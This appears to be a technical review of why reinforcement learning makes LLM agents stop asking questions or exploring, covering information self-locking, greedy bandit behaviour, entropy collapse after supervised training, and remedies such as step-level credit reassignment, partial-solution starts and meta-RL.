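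Suppose a medical agent can guess the diagnosis from the opening description 40 percent of the time. If it asks a good question, it succeeds 90 percent of the time when it reads the answer correctly and 40 percent when it misreads it. An agent that reads the answer correctly only 2 percent of the time gains one percentage point by asking. Detecting that difference at two standard errors would take about 19,000 attempts with the question and 19,000 without it. Training would therefore barely favor asking, and a small penalty per question would make it favor guessing instead.

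If misreading an answer also confuses the agent, so that its success rate falls to 30 percent, asking is worthwhile only when the agent reads the answer correctly more than one time in six. Below that level, training discourages the agent from asking, just as it discouraged the agent at the door from entering.

### Information self-locking

Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) named this pattern in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* and separately measured its two parts, which they call *action selection* (choosing questions) and *belief tracking* (using the answers). An agent is self-locked when it is poor at both and the reward does too little to improve either.

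One of Zou and colleagues' main tasks is preference estimation. A simulated user has a hidden weight for each attribute of some items, and the agent has to estimate the weights. In each round, the agent picks two items and a few attributes, and the user states which item is better on those attributes. A question counts as informative if each item beats the other on at least one of the chosen attributes, since otherwise the answer is obvious in advance. The researchers measured belief tracking by how much closer the agent's estimate moved to the true weights.

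The other task, MediQ, gives the agent a short case description and a multiple-choice medical question. The agent can question a patient, played by another language model. Here the measure of action selection is the number of new clinical facts each question brings out, and the measure of belief tracking is the change in the agent's confidence in the right answer relative to the strongest wrong one.

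After training with PPO, a 7-billion-parameter model earned more reward on both tasks and its belief tracking improved slightly, but its questions became no more informative and sometimes became less so.

To test whether poor reading was hiding the value of good questions, they replayed the same questions and answers with a better reader, either a set of hand-written rules or a stronger language model. Informative questions then correlated much more strongly with reward. This is the most direct evidence for their explanation, because only the reader changed.

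They also replaced every patient answer in MediQ with "Unknown".

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Score with real answers | 41.25 | 61.00 |
| Score with every answer "Unknown" | 30.50 | 55.50 |
| Loss | 10.75 | 5.50 |
| Consistency of beliefs | 78.7 | 92.8 |

The trained agent relied less on the patient and held more firmly to its first judgment. Its score rose by 25 points without any answers and by 19.75 points with them, so it mainly learned to do better from the opening description. That is an improvement, and an agent with a better first judgment has reason to change it less often. The test shows that training did not teach the agent to use the patient's answers, but it can't show how much the agent would have gained by learning to use them.

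### How long the agent stays locked

Zou and colleagues also prove a theorem about agents that start out poor at both skills. Let $I$ be how much a perfect reasoner would learn from the agent's questions, and let $C$ be how much the agent's own beliefs move toward the truth. For a small learning rate $\eta$, one update can raise them by at most about

$$\Delta I \le \eta\,\alpha\,C, \qquad \Delta C \le \eta\,(\beta_I I + \beta_C C),$$

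where $\alpha$, $\beta_I$ and $\beta_C$ are constants that depend on the task. Questions can improve only as fast as the agent's present reading ability allows. Reading can improve a little by itself, because the agent can learn to make more of the same answers, but better questions would help it improve faster.

Growth in proportion to the present level is at most exponential. If the larger of the two quantities starts at $x_0$ and the agent counts as having escaped at $x^*$, the escape takes at least about

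$$\frac{1}{\eta m}\log\frac{x^*}{x_0}$$

updates, where $m$ is the larger of $\alpha$ and $\beta_I+\beta_C$. The bound that Zou and colleagues derive has this form.

The bound guarantees only a fairly mild delay. An agent that starts at a hundredth of the escape level needs at least $4.6/(\eta m)$ updates to escape, and one that starts at a ten-thousandth needs at least twice as many. Escape could take much longer, because the theorem limits how fast the skills can grow but does not rule out that they shrink. Zou and colleagues conclude that an agent is unlikely to recover without outside help, but this rests more on their experiments than on the bound.

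The proof also assumes that misreading does the same harm whichever question the agent asks. This excludes cases where a detailed answer confuses an agent that reads poorly more than an empty answer would. The theorem therefore covers agents that training barely pushes toward better questions, but not agents that training pushes away from them.

### Moving credit to the informative steps

AREW, the correction Zou and colleagues propose, labels individual steps. A question gets +1 if it brought out new information and −1 if it did not. A belief-tracking step gets +1 if the agent's stated confidence in the correct answer rose after the reply and −1 if it fell. If an attempt has $P$ positive and $N$ negative steps, the trainer adds $\lambda/P$ to the advantage of each positive step and subtracts $\lambda/N$ from the advantage of each negative step, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction.

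The additions sum to zero, so AREW moves credit between the steps of an attempt without changing the total. For example, a failed attempt might have three informative questions and two uninformative ones, each with an advantage of −0.5. With $\lambda = 1$, AREW raises the advantage of each informative question to about −0.17 and lowers that of each uninformative one to −1. If every step has the same label, the advantages don't change.

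The table shows average reward on the test sets, multiplied by 100. In the troubleshooting tasks, the agent must diagnose a user's technical problem by asking questions.

| Task | Qwen 7B, PPO | Qwen 7B, with AREW | Llama 8B, PPO | Llama 8B, with AREW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences, two attributes per question | 24.0 | 49.3 | 27.3 | 54.7 |
| Preferences, three attributes per question | 18.3 | 80.3 | 11.0 | 77.7 |
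| MediQ | 50.5 | 61.3 | 63.5 | 70.8 |
| Troubleshooting, easy | 37.3 | 41.0 | 24.3 | 44.3 |
| Troubleshooting, hard | 21.3 | 42.3 | 31.0 | 49.0 |

(PPO scored 61.0 on MediQ in the test with withheld answers, so that test must have used a different run or setting.)

On preferences with three attributes, labeling only the questions raised Qwen's score to 32.0, and adding labels for belief tracking raised it to 80.3. Qwen's main obstacle on this task therefore seems to have been keeping track of what the answers revealed. Llama reached 73.0 with the question labels alone.

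A test with deliberately wrong labels gives some idea of how much results vary between runs. When Zou and colleagues flipped 10 percent of the labels, Qwen's score on the three-attribute task fell from 80.3 to 40.0, but with 20 percent flipped it was 65.0. With half of them flipped, the labels contain no information, yet the score was 30.3, 12 points above plain PPO. Gains of 50 or 60 points are too large to be explained by this variation, but the smaller ones in the table might be partly luck. The belief labels also depend on knowing the correct answer to each problem, and they give the trainer more detailed feedback than a single reward at the end.

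Self-locking also appeared with GRPO, so comparing several attempts at one problem did not prevent it. In a simulated telephone-support task, the agent and the customer can each make repairs. An agent trained with PPO came to guide the customer through repairs and used its own tools less. This solved some problems, but the agent still struggled with those that only it could repair. AREW raised the average reward from 0.20 to 0.50 over the same 70 updates.

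### Looking around without a task

Agents can gather information by exploring as well as by asking questions. In an unfamiliar house, for example, an agent can open cupboards before it decides what to do. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave agents up to 100 steps to explore three text environments without a task, and measured the share of important places, objects and possible actions the agents discovered.

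| Model | Share discovered |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after GRPO on tasks | 12.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-4B after GRPO on tasks | 18.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% |

Training on task reward reduced exploration in both small models. In a simulated science laboratory, Qwen2.5-7B stopped after an average of 7 steps, compared with 63 before training. Part of this drop may be because the model became worse at following the instruction to explore, since every training attempt had included a task to finish. But the trained agents also seldom looked for information when they had a task. In failed attempts, they used only 1.0 percent of their actions to look for information, and 63.4 percent of their actions repeated an earlier one.

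Ye and colleagues then gave each explorer's notes to the same untrained Qwen3-4B model and had it carry out tasks. Notes from Claude Opus 4.5 raised its success rate by 8.6 points on average, while notes from the small models lowered it slightly. A model that explored poorly could still use good information collected by another model, so reading was not the main obstacle here. This suggests that an agent can get into the habit of not looking for information even if it reads well.

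When one training attempt in six was free exploration, with reward for the share of discoverable things the agent found, information-seeking actions rose to 7.5 percent of actions in failed attempts. Average task success rose from 68.4 to 70.9 percent for the larger model and from 73.9 to 77.2 percent for the smaller one. Letting these agents explore before each task added about 2 more points, while exploring first slightly hurt agents trained on tasks alone. The reward requires a list of what there is to discover. The researchers could compile one for these environments, but it would be harder to write for the open web.

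### Exploring within an attempt and across training

"Exploration" can refer to what an agent does during one attempt or to how its behavior varies over the course of training. Within an attempt, the agent tries something, sees the result and adjusts. Its parameters stay the same, and what it learned is lost when the attempt ends unless it is saved somewhere. Across training, exploration means that the agent behaves differently in different attempts. The training update compares these attempts, so the variation between them determines what the model becomes.

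Exploring within an attempt is different from having a random policy. Suppose an agent always tries five buttons in order and then keeps pressing the one that gave the highest reward. It explores thoroughly within each attempt, though its policy has zero entropy. An agent that picks a button at random at the start and presses it 50 times varies a great deal between attempts but never explores within one. Training on these attempts would cover every button but include no examples of comparing them, so it could not reinforce the habit of comparing.

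An agent can also get stuck on a poor choice when its model is no longer being trained. In *APEX* (2026), an agent based on Gemini 3 Flash played the same small maze 20 times and kept written reflections from one game to the next. It settled on a route to a reward of 40 and never found the cell worth 80, which a version without memory occasionally reached. In most of the three text adventure games, the agent with memory had a higher average score but a lower best score. This resembles lock-in, but the cause is the notes in the prompt, so deleting them would restore the original behavior. Deleting notes would not remove a habit learned in training, because it is stored in the model's parameters. Training across linked episodes, which the next section covers, uses this kind of memory to teach exploration.

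When training makes an agent's actions less varied, the loss of variety is greater over long attempts. If training lowers the agent's entropy from 0.5 to 0.4 at each step of a 50-step attempt, the effective number of different attempts shrinks by a factor of $e^5$, or about 150. *Long-MDR* (2026) reports that as entropy fell and reward leveled off, agents that research questions over many steps increasingly repeated a narrow set of research behaviors.

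### Greedy choices

The simplest test of exploration within an attempt is a bandit task, in which the agent chooses repeatedly among the same options and sees its past results. Schmied and colleagues used one with 50 choices per attempt and up to 20 colored buttons, each giving a noisy reward around its own average. They found three weaknesses in Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters before any reinforcement learning.

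**Greediness** is a strong preference for the best option among the few tried so far. Given ten buttons, the smallest model tried 40 percent of them and the larger models tried 65 percent. They tried almost all of these within their first ten choices. Without written reasoning, every model tried only about a quarter of the buttons.

**Frequency bias** is a tendency to copy whichever action appears most often in the history, even if it earns little reward. To measure it, the researchers wrote histories in which one action was repeated up to 100 times. The smallest model chose the most frequent action 96 percent of the time. The largest did so only 14 percent of the time, but it was still greedy.

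**The knowing-doing gap** is a failure to act on a correct conclusion. The researchers asked the largest model to apply the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, which scores each option by its average reward plus a bonus that is larger for options tried less often. The model correctly identified the option with the highest score 87 percent of the time. When it did, it chose that option in only about a quarter of cases. In 64 percent, it chose the best of the options it had already tried.

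Reinforcement learning reduced these weaknesses. After 30,000 updates, the smallest model tried about half of the ten buttons, 12 percentage points more than before training. At 10,000 updates it was trying fewer than before training, so a shorter run would have led to the opposite conclusion. The share of choices that copied the most frequent action fell from 70 to 35 percent when the history contained few repetitions, but copying remained common when it contained many.

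The same model also improved at tic-tac-toe, in which its moves change the state of the game. Its average result against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75, where 1 is a win and −1 is a loss. Against a strong search program, it went from losing nearly every game to drawing on average. However, it needed a list of legal moves in the prompt to do well.

Schmied and colleagues tried seven ways to add exploration, with mixed results. Two clearly helped:

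- **Trying every option first.** Forcing the agent to press each button once at the start of an attempt greatly improved its choices. In an earlier version of the study, Schmied and colleagues report that this brought the untrained 27-billion-parameter model close to UCB. It supplies the exploration from outside and teaches the model nothing.
- **A bonus during training.** An extra reward of 1 for each untried button raised coverage from 50 to 70 percent. This changed the model itself, so it explored more within later attempts.

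Written reasoning also helped. The smallest model, trained without it, barely matched the untrained model that reasoned first. But in the earlier household and shopping tasks, removing the reasoning usually improved group-based training. In a bandit task, the agent has to compare a list of numbers, which is hard without writing, so the benefit of reasoning there may outweigh the loss of variety it causes.

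### Better on average, but sometimes stuck

*When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reached a less favorable conclusion about the same kind of training. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on bandits with five options. Each attempt lasted 50 choices in training and 300 in testing. The prompt listed how often the agent had tried each option and its average reward. The researchers compared three rewards for reinforcement learning: the actual payoff, the chosen option's true average payoff on a scale from 0 to 1, and a reward for matching UCB's choice. They also trained a version on worked examples of UCB.

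The last column of the table gives the share of attempts in which, from the 150th choice on, the agent never chose the best option.

| Agent | Average reward, 50 choices | Average reward, 300 choices | Best option abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0% |
| Trained on actual payoff | 0.81 | 1.01 | 4.7% |
| Trained on true average payoff | 0.84 | 1.01 | 6.2% |
| Trained to match UCB | 0.92 | 1.05 | 9.4% |
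| Trained on UCB examples | 0.92 | 1.05 | 6.2% |
| UCB itself | 0.91 | 1.04 | 4.7% |
| Always greedy | 0.91 | 1.01 | 25.0% |

Every trained agent earned more than the untrained model, but each sometimes abandoned the best option, which the untrained model never did. With only 64 test attempts, 9.4 percent is six attempts and 4.7 percent is three. The agent trained on actual payoffs did no worse than UCB on this measure. The evidence of excessive greed is stronger for the agent trained to match UCB, because its written reasoning shows how it went wrong.

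After $t$ choices, UCB adds a bonus of $c\sqrt{\log t/N}$ to the average reward of an option it has tried $N$ times. The bonus grows with $t$ while the option isn't chosen, so UCB eventually tries it again. The trained agent nearly always wrote $c\sqrt{\log(N+1)/N}$ instead, which depends only on $N$ and therefore stays fixed while the option isn't chosen.

Suppose there are two options and $c$ is 0.5, the value Chen and colleagues used. One option gave a reward of −0.5 on its only try, and the other has averaged 0.5. UCB tries the first option again after about 125 choices. Under the agent's formula, the first option's score stays at about −0.08. The agent shows the hot stove effect within a single attempt, because it never tries that option again, however good the option really is.

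Chen and colleagues suggest that the agent learned this from the imitation reward. UCB chooses the greedy option more often as an attempt goes on, so an agent can match most of UCB's choices by being greedy. The length of training attempts may also have contributed. With only 50 choices, an agent has little time to benefit from retrying a disappointing option, and the always-greedy rule did as well as UCB over that period.

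Average reward can hide these failures. Suppose one agent always identifies the best option but spends 20 percent of its choices on options that give 1 less reward, losing an average of 0.2 per choice. Another commits to the best option in 90 percent of attempts and to one that gives 0.5 less in the other 10 percent, losing an average of only 0.05. Training on average reward favors the second agent, even though it gets stuck in one attempt out of ten. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a stuck attempt does. A shopping assistant that occasionally misses the best product does little harm, but a medical agent that drops the right diagnosis after one misleading answer could do a great deal.

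The two bandit studies are therefore compatible, because the two models needed opposite changes to earn more reward. The Gemma model began by trying too few options, and training made it try more. The Qwen model began by spreading its choices too widely, with only 45 percent of its first 50 choices going to the best option, and training made it commit sooner. The studies also measured different failures. An agent that tries every button once has full coverage, even if it then abandons the best one because of a single bad result.

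Training doesn't necessarily make an agent worse at changing its approach within an attempt. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues describe the trained agents in their key-and-hammer puzzle as decisive rather than stubborn, if switching tools had succeeded often enough before training.

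## What keeps neglected actions in play?

A trainer can weaken learned avoidance by making the agent more skilled before reinforcement learning starts. During training, the trainer can put the agent in the neglected state, keep its choices varied, or change what the update reinforces.

### Starting with more skill

In the door example, raising the starting chance of the good action from 5 to 20 percent prevents most of the avoidance.

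Demonstrations teach that skill quickly. Supervised training on an example of the good action raises its logit at a rate proportional to $1-q$, while the policy gradient raises it at a rate proportional to $p\,q(1-q)$. With $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.01$, the supervised rate is 200 times as high. Demonstrations also raised the score of the household agent that had scored zero with reinforcement learning alone.

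But too much imitation removes the variety that reinforcement learning needs. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (ICML 2026 workshop), Aphale and Liu trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,000 worked programming problems. They saved the model after different numbers of passes over the examples and gave each saved version the same 400 updates of GRPO, with three random seeds.

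| Passes over the examples | Entropy before RL | Pass@1 before RL | Peak pass@10 during RL | Pass@10 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 80.6% | 59.7% |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3% | 75.0% | 64.3% |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 67.1% | 59.4% |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3% | 60.8% | 56.6% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 48.1% | 55.3% |

The version that looked best before reinforcement learning did worst afterward. The size of the effect is unclear: the final score in the last row is higher than the supposed peak, so the two evaluations can't be directly comparable. In the final evaluation, the first and last versions differed by about 4 points, not 32. All five versions also had a lower pass@10 after reinforcement learning than before.

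Aphale and Liu explain the failure by groups with equal rewards. With groups of eight, more than half of the groups contribute no update once the success rate $p$ satisfies

$$(1-p)^8 + p^8 > \tfrac12,$$

which for a struggling model means below 8.3 percent. In one seed, the version with the most imitation fell to a success rate of 2 percent by update 200, where 85 percent of groups are uninformative. This explains why the model had trouble recovering. It doesn't explain why the success rate fell so far in the first place, since groups with equal rewards don't push the policy anywhere.

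One proposal is to measure entropy before reinforcement learning and treat a model below 0.18 as high risk. Across the 15 runs, higher entropy went with a higher peak (a rank correlation of 0.69), but the 0.18 threshold was a poor way to sort good versions from bad. It flagged the 1.9-pass version, which finished best, and in the seed used to set the threshold, it cleared the 3.8-pass version, which finished second worst. A second model, DeepSeek-Coder with 6.7 billion parameters, started with success rates of 35 to 41 percent, and all four of its versions improved slightly. Low entropy seems to be a warning mainly for models that start with low success rates.

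Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, found a similar result in mathematics. Supervised training on correct solutions raised the single-try success rate, but during subsequent reinforcement learning, entropy fell to as little as 0.01 and pass@64 began to drop after about 100 updates.

Models can also gain skill from easier tasks, but the evidence on this conflicts. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied a graph-search task that the starting model never solved. Denser rewards, diversity incentives and better credit assignment all failed, but adding easier versions of the task to the training set worked without any change to the algorithm.

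Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) found in *POPE* that adding easier problems to training limited progress on hard ones. They mixed mathematics problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed in all of 128 attempts with problems it solved about 30 percent of the time. The model improved faster on the hard problems at first, but leveled off at a lower success rate than when it trained on the hard problems alone. Mixing in problems it solved 60 percent of the time produced even worse results.

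A smaller experiment in the same paper suggests why the results differ. Qu and colleagues trained a model on one hard problem paired with one easy problem. A closely related easy problem slightly sped up learning on the hard one, while an unrelated one slowed it greatly, even though the two easy problems were equally easy for the model at the start. They attribute this to ray interference, the competition between tasks that share parameters. Small and large graph searches need the same procedure, but two competition problems may have little in common. Easier tasks therefore help when they exercise the missing skill, so choosing them requires knowing what that skill is.

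### Starting inside the neglected state

A trainer can also place the agent directly in states it would otherwise rarely reach. Kakade and Langford, in whose two-state example learning stalled once the agent rarely visited one state, proposed starting attempts from a range of states. Go-Explore, a later method for Atari games, stored the states it had reached and returned to promising ones before exploring further.

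Suppose a share $m$ of attempts start in the room and the rest start at the door. The logits for entering ($x$) and for the good action ($y$) now change at the rates

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = (1-m)\,p(1-p)(q-0.5), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = \big[m + (1-m)p\big]\,q(1-q).$$

The term $m\,q(1-q)$ does not contain $p$, so the agent learns to act well in the room even if it never enters by itself. In the first equation, $p$ still falls until $q$ reaches 0.5, but $q$ now gets there in a reasonable time. Separating the variables as before gives the agent's lowest chance of entering when it starts at $p = 0.5$.

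| Starting chance of the good action | No attempts start in the room | 10% start there | 50% start there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.067 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.032 | 0.20 |
| 0.01 | 2 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.0027 | 0.026 |

In the bottom row, one attempt in ten starts inside the room, so the agent enters less often for a while but then recovers, rather than locking in to staying out. By the time the good action reaches 99 percent, it is entering half the time again.

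For a language model solving a mathematics problem, a partly written solution serves the same purpose as the room. The trainer adds the first part of a correct solution to the prompt, and the model continues from there. The trainer masks the borrowed part so that the model doesn't learn to imitate it.

Setlur and colleagues call their version PrefixRL. They took 1,000 problems that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had failed 512 times and kept sampling until the model had solved each one once. They then cut each solution at three random points between 40 and 80 percent of its length, and trained on these 3,000 partial solutions along with the original problems. Even including the initial sampling, PrefixRL reached a given training reward with half the computation of supervised training followed by reinforcement learning. Its final accuracy on the original problems, without partial solutions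 to start from, was more than 45 percentage points higher.

One reason, according to their theory, is that ordinary training in the worst case needs a number of attempts that grows exponentially with the length of the solution, because reward appears only when every step is right. An agent that starts from a partial solution near the end can learn the last steps first and work backward, so the number of attempts grows only polynomially. They also prove that using partial solutions does not change which policy is best, provided that they come from correct solutions that some single policy in the model's class could produce.

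An agent started at the door must still learn to enter during ordinary attempts. Language models seem to learn some of this without training on ordinary attempts. When Setlur and colleagues trained a model only to continue partial solutions, its success on the full problems also rose, though more slowly if the partial solutions were very long. A model with separate parameters for each state could not transfer learning this way. In one test, they trained the model on a problem with a related problem and its solution in the prompt. Within four tries, it then solved the first problem 63 percent of the time and the related one, which it had not had to solve in training, 60 percent of the time. Ordinary training on the first problem alone reached 18 percent.

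Qu and colleagues looked for the source of this transfer. Their method, POPE, gives the model the shortest opening of a human-written solution that leads to at least one success, and trains on equal numbers of problems with and without it. Models often go back over earlier steps as they reason, so after a borrowed opening they can end up practicing in states they could also reach without help. To test this, Qu and colleagues told the model not to restate or revisit the borrowed part. It then solved more problems with help and fewer without it.

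A fixed opening becomes too easy as the model improves. The method of Beliaev (2026), in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, adjusts the length throughout training to keep the success rate near 50 percent, where the variance of a pass-or-fail reward, $s(1-s)$, is largest. If $h_t$ is the share of the solution given at adjustment $t$ and $s_t$ is the resulting success rate, the next share is

$$h_{t+1} = h_t + (0.5 - s_t)\,\frac{h_t-h_{t-1}}{s_t-s_{t-1}}.$$

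If cutting the share from 0.55 to 0.50 lowered the success rate from 65 to 60 percent, the formula would give a new share of 0.40, but a limit on each step would stop the change at 0.45. Harder problems get somewhat more help than easier ones. The maximum share shrinks to zero over the last fifth of training, so the model finishes training without help.

With equal training computation, this reached 2.1 times GRPO's accuracy on held-out problems for a 0.6-billion-parameter model and 1.6 times for a 1.7-billion-parameter one. The comparison leaves out the attempts used to set the initial lengths, about 37,000 by the paper's description.

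Choosing where to restart is a separate problem. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) has the model find the step where its attempt went wrong, then samples several continuations from there. It reports better results than GRPO and finds that the benefit depends on how well the model locates its errors. AXPO uses the same kind of reset when it resamples failed tool calls from the marker that opens them.

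These results are strong, but the three methods that use partial solutions were all tested on mathematics, and two of them share a lead researcher. A half-written proof is only text, so a trainer can restore it easily. To restart a coding agent halfway through a task, the trainer has to restore its files and running programs as well. A live website or a conversation with a customer may be impossible to restore. The trainer also needs a complete solution to take partial ones from, or enough computation to find one.

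### Keeping the policy spread out

A third approach lets the agent start every attempt normally but stops its probabilities from becoming too extreme. An entropy bonus with weight $\beta$ on the choice at the door changes the gradient for entering to

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = p(1-p)\big[(q-0.5) - \beta x\big].$$

The pressure to stay out balances the bonus at $x = (q-0.5)/\beta$. With $q = 0.01$ and a bonus weight of $\beta = 0.1$, the agent ends up entering 0.74 percent of the time, so it still gets some practice. With a weight of 0.001, as in the RAGEN experiments, the probability of entering falls to about $10^{-213}$. A bonus therefore protects a neglected action only if its weight is a reasonable fraction of the reward the agent gives up by trying the action.

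The KL penalty has a similar balance point, measured from the starting model instead of from equal probabilities. Wang and colleagues, in their path-finding study, prove that at a stable point every action that keeps any probability has one proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\big(v(a)/\beta\big),$$

where $v(a)$ is the chance that the action leads to a correct path. This limits change in both directions. If the starting model gives an action a probability of one in a million, and the action always succeeds where the alternatives always fail, a penalty of $\beta = 0.1$ holds it to about 2 percent. In their experiments, training without the penalty left the model with a single route for each pair of points. The penalty preserved more routes, at the cost of lower accuracy on the training problems. It helps most when the starting model is already good.

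The third common measure is to raise the upper clipping limit. DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, lets a token's probability rise to 1.28 times its old value on one batch instead of 1.2 times, while keeping the lower limit at 0.8. A token then needs at least 19 batches to climb from a probability of 0.001 to 0.1, compared with 26 under the ordinary upper limit. *Learning on the Job* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on competitive programming with each upper limit. Entropy fell steadily and test results were poor under the ordinary limit, whereas entropy rose and test accuracy improved greatly under the higher one.

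Neither measure worked on problems that the model never solved. Qu and colleagues tried an entropy bonus combined with a KL penalty, and separately a higher upper limit. In both cases entropy grew out of control, and the model solved about as many hard problems as it did under ordinary training. When they rewarded the model for at least one success among several attempts, it solved fewer. All of these methods help a model hold on to rare successes or find them a little more often, so they are of little use when the model almost never succeeds.

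The other difficulty is that entropy bonuses usually apply to tokens. If a response $Y$ contains an action $A$, the entropy of the response splits into two parts:

$$H(Y) = H(A) + H(Y\mid A).$$

The second part is variety in wording and reasoning for a given action. The bonus rewards both parts equally. Suppose an agent writes 200 tokens before it acts, and one of them determines whether it enters the room. If the agent goes from entering 1 percent of the time to half the time, the average entropy per token rises by only about 0.003. It can raise entropy more than that by varying its phrasing, without losing the reward it would lose by entering a room it can't handle.

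In the tests of *DyJR* (2026), adding a token entropy bonus to GRPO barely changed average accuracy on six benchmarks, which was 29.7 percent with the bonus and 29.8 without it. The paper's own method, which keeps the model close to recent successful attempts, reached 34.1 percent. This result is for a single setting of the bonus, and entropy regularization did help the visual agent with the zoom tool. Aphale and Liu had a more striking failure when they raised the entropy of the model they had given the most imitation training. They used label smoothing, which trains the model to give a little probability to every token in the vocabulary. Pass@1 before reinforcement learning rose to 60 percent, the best in the study, but peak pass@10 during reinforcement learning was only 21.4 percent, the worst. The KL penalty didn't help that model either.

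Low token entropy can be misleading too. In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025), token entropy collapsed in a 7-billion-parameter model while the variety of its reasoning strategies stayed high. Most tokens carry out routine steps, and a model can become certain of those while still choosing among several plans.

### Limiting how far one reward can push

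The policy gradient keeps reinforcing an action for as long as it does better than average. Even a small advantage can therefore push its probability close to 1, given enough training. *Action-conditioned TD error* changes this. (TD stands for temporal difference, the gap between successive estimates of value.) The usual one-step estimate of the advantage is $r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$. The modified version subtracts the estimate for the action actually taken:

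$$r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a).$$

Suppose an action always earns 1, its estimate starts at 0, and each update moves the estimate and the action's logit by the same amount. The first attempt raises both by 1. After that, the reward matches the estimate, so the action's logit stops rising however often the agent repeats it. In a task with a single decision, each action's final probability is proportional to its starting probability times $e^{R(a)}$, where $R(a)$ is its reward. The policy at which the reward and the KL penalty balance has the same form.

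If the estimates at the door are accurate, an agent that starts at $p = 0.5$ would still enter 38 percent of the time while the room is worth 0.01, and only 62 percent of the time once it is worth 1. Multiplying all rewards by ten changes these figures to 0.74 percent and 99.3 percent. The method keeps the agent trying bad options as well as neglected ones, and the scale of the reward determines how often.

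Action-conditioned TD error has worked as intended only in small tables of states and actions. In one test, a three-layer transformer played the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, where the best strategy alternates between cooperating and defecting. PPO found that strategy immediately. Action-conditioned TD error produced mixed strategies that differed from run to run and may have been drifting toward random choice. The results also depended on small details of the implementation. An attempt to compare the two methods on a text adventure failed because the models did not learn to play the game.

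Q-learning is a more established alternative. It estimates the value of each action assuming the agent makes the best choices afterward, rather than the choices it currently makes. On the path-finding task, Wang and colleagues found that Q-learning matched the policy gradient's training accuracy, did better on new problems and kept several valid routes. However, it needed a reward for each step, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero when only the finished path was rewarded.

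### Rewarding several linked attempts

Entering the room looks unprofitable partly because each attempt is scored alone. If the agent could remember what happened and try again, a failed visit would be worth something. *Meta-reinforcement learning* trains an agent on this basis. In LaMer, the method of Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, the agent gets up to three tries at the same task. After each failure it writes a reflection, which stays in the prompt for the next try. If $g_n$ is the reward earned from a given action to the end of try $n$, that action's return is

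$$G_n = g_n + \sum_{m>n}\gamma^{\,m-n}g_m,$$

where the later terms are the total rewards of later tries. With $\gamma = 0.6$, an action in a failed first try still gets a return of 0.6 if the second try earns 1.

Suppose the agent at the door always plays three linked attempts. Staying out each time has an expected return of $0.5 \times (1 + 0.6 + 0.36) = 0.98$. Entering first, with a 10 percent chance of picking the good action, and then choosing correctly twice has an expected return of $0.1 + 0.6 + 0.36 = 1.06$. Exploring now has the higher return, but only if the agent uses what it learned. If it goes back to staying out whenever it fails to infer the right action from the first attempt, it has to succeed at that inference about five times in six for entering to have the higher return. An agent that succeeds less often would still learn to avoid the room.

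Jiang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on three tasks and compared LaMer with GiGPO, the strongest ordinary method they tested. Both used the same number of attempts per update. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on the first try and within three tries.

| Task | GiGPO, first try | LaMer, first try | GiGPO, three tries | LaMer, three tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 42.4 | 44.1 | 55.9 |
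| MineSweeper | 52.0 | 44.1 | 55.1 | 74.4 |
| WebShop | 73.4 | 67.8 | 75.2 | 89.1 |

The LaMer agent gained 13 to 30 points from extra tries, while the ordinary agent mostly repeated itself and hardly improved. LaMer's sequences of actions were also more varied. Jiang and colleagues counted distinct sequences of states and actions, so rewording can't account for the added variety. On two kinds of household task that neither agent had trained on, LaMer scored 81.0 and 50.2 percent, against 58.1 and 36.0 percent for ordinary reinforcement learning. Both memory and exploration contribute to the gain. Keeping only the reflections in the prompt worked better than keeping the full record, and keeping only the record of past tries lowered the Sokoban score from 55.9 to 34.8 percent.

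The agent lost some first-try success on two of the three tasks, which is a poor trade if it will get only one try once deployed. Training took about twice as long, because each try has to wait for the one before it to finish. The conference version of *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2026) reports that it took two to three times as long.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

Take the earlier case of an agent that can expect a single success in its remaining 100,000 attempts, with a visit rate of 1 in 1,000 and a 1 percent chance of the good action. Before counting anything the agent learns along the way, the remedies change that number as follows:

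- Ten times as many attempts give 10 successes.
- An entropy bonus that holds the visit rate at 0.74 percent gives about 7.
- Demonstrations that raise the chance of the good action to 20 percent give 20.
- Starting a tenth of the attempts in the room gives about 100.
- Demonstrations and starts in the room together give about 2,000.

The ranking of these methods depends on how likely the agent is to choose the good action. If that chance were one in a million, starting 10,000 attempts in the room would produce about 0.01 successes on average. The agent would then need demonstrations, a partial solution that reaches past the difficult choice, or practice on a related task.

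| Main cause | How to recognize it | What fits | Main risk or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low skill | The agent fails even when it starts in the state | Demonstrations, related easier tasks, longer partial solutions | Imitation can narrow the policy |
| Low visit rate | The agent improves quickly when it starts in the state, but seldom gets there | Starts in that state, or a curiosity bonus | The trainer must restore the state, and a bonus can make visits a habit |
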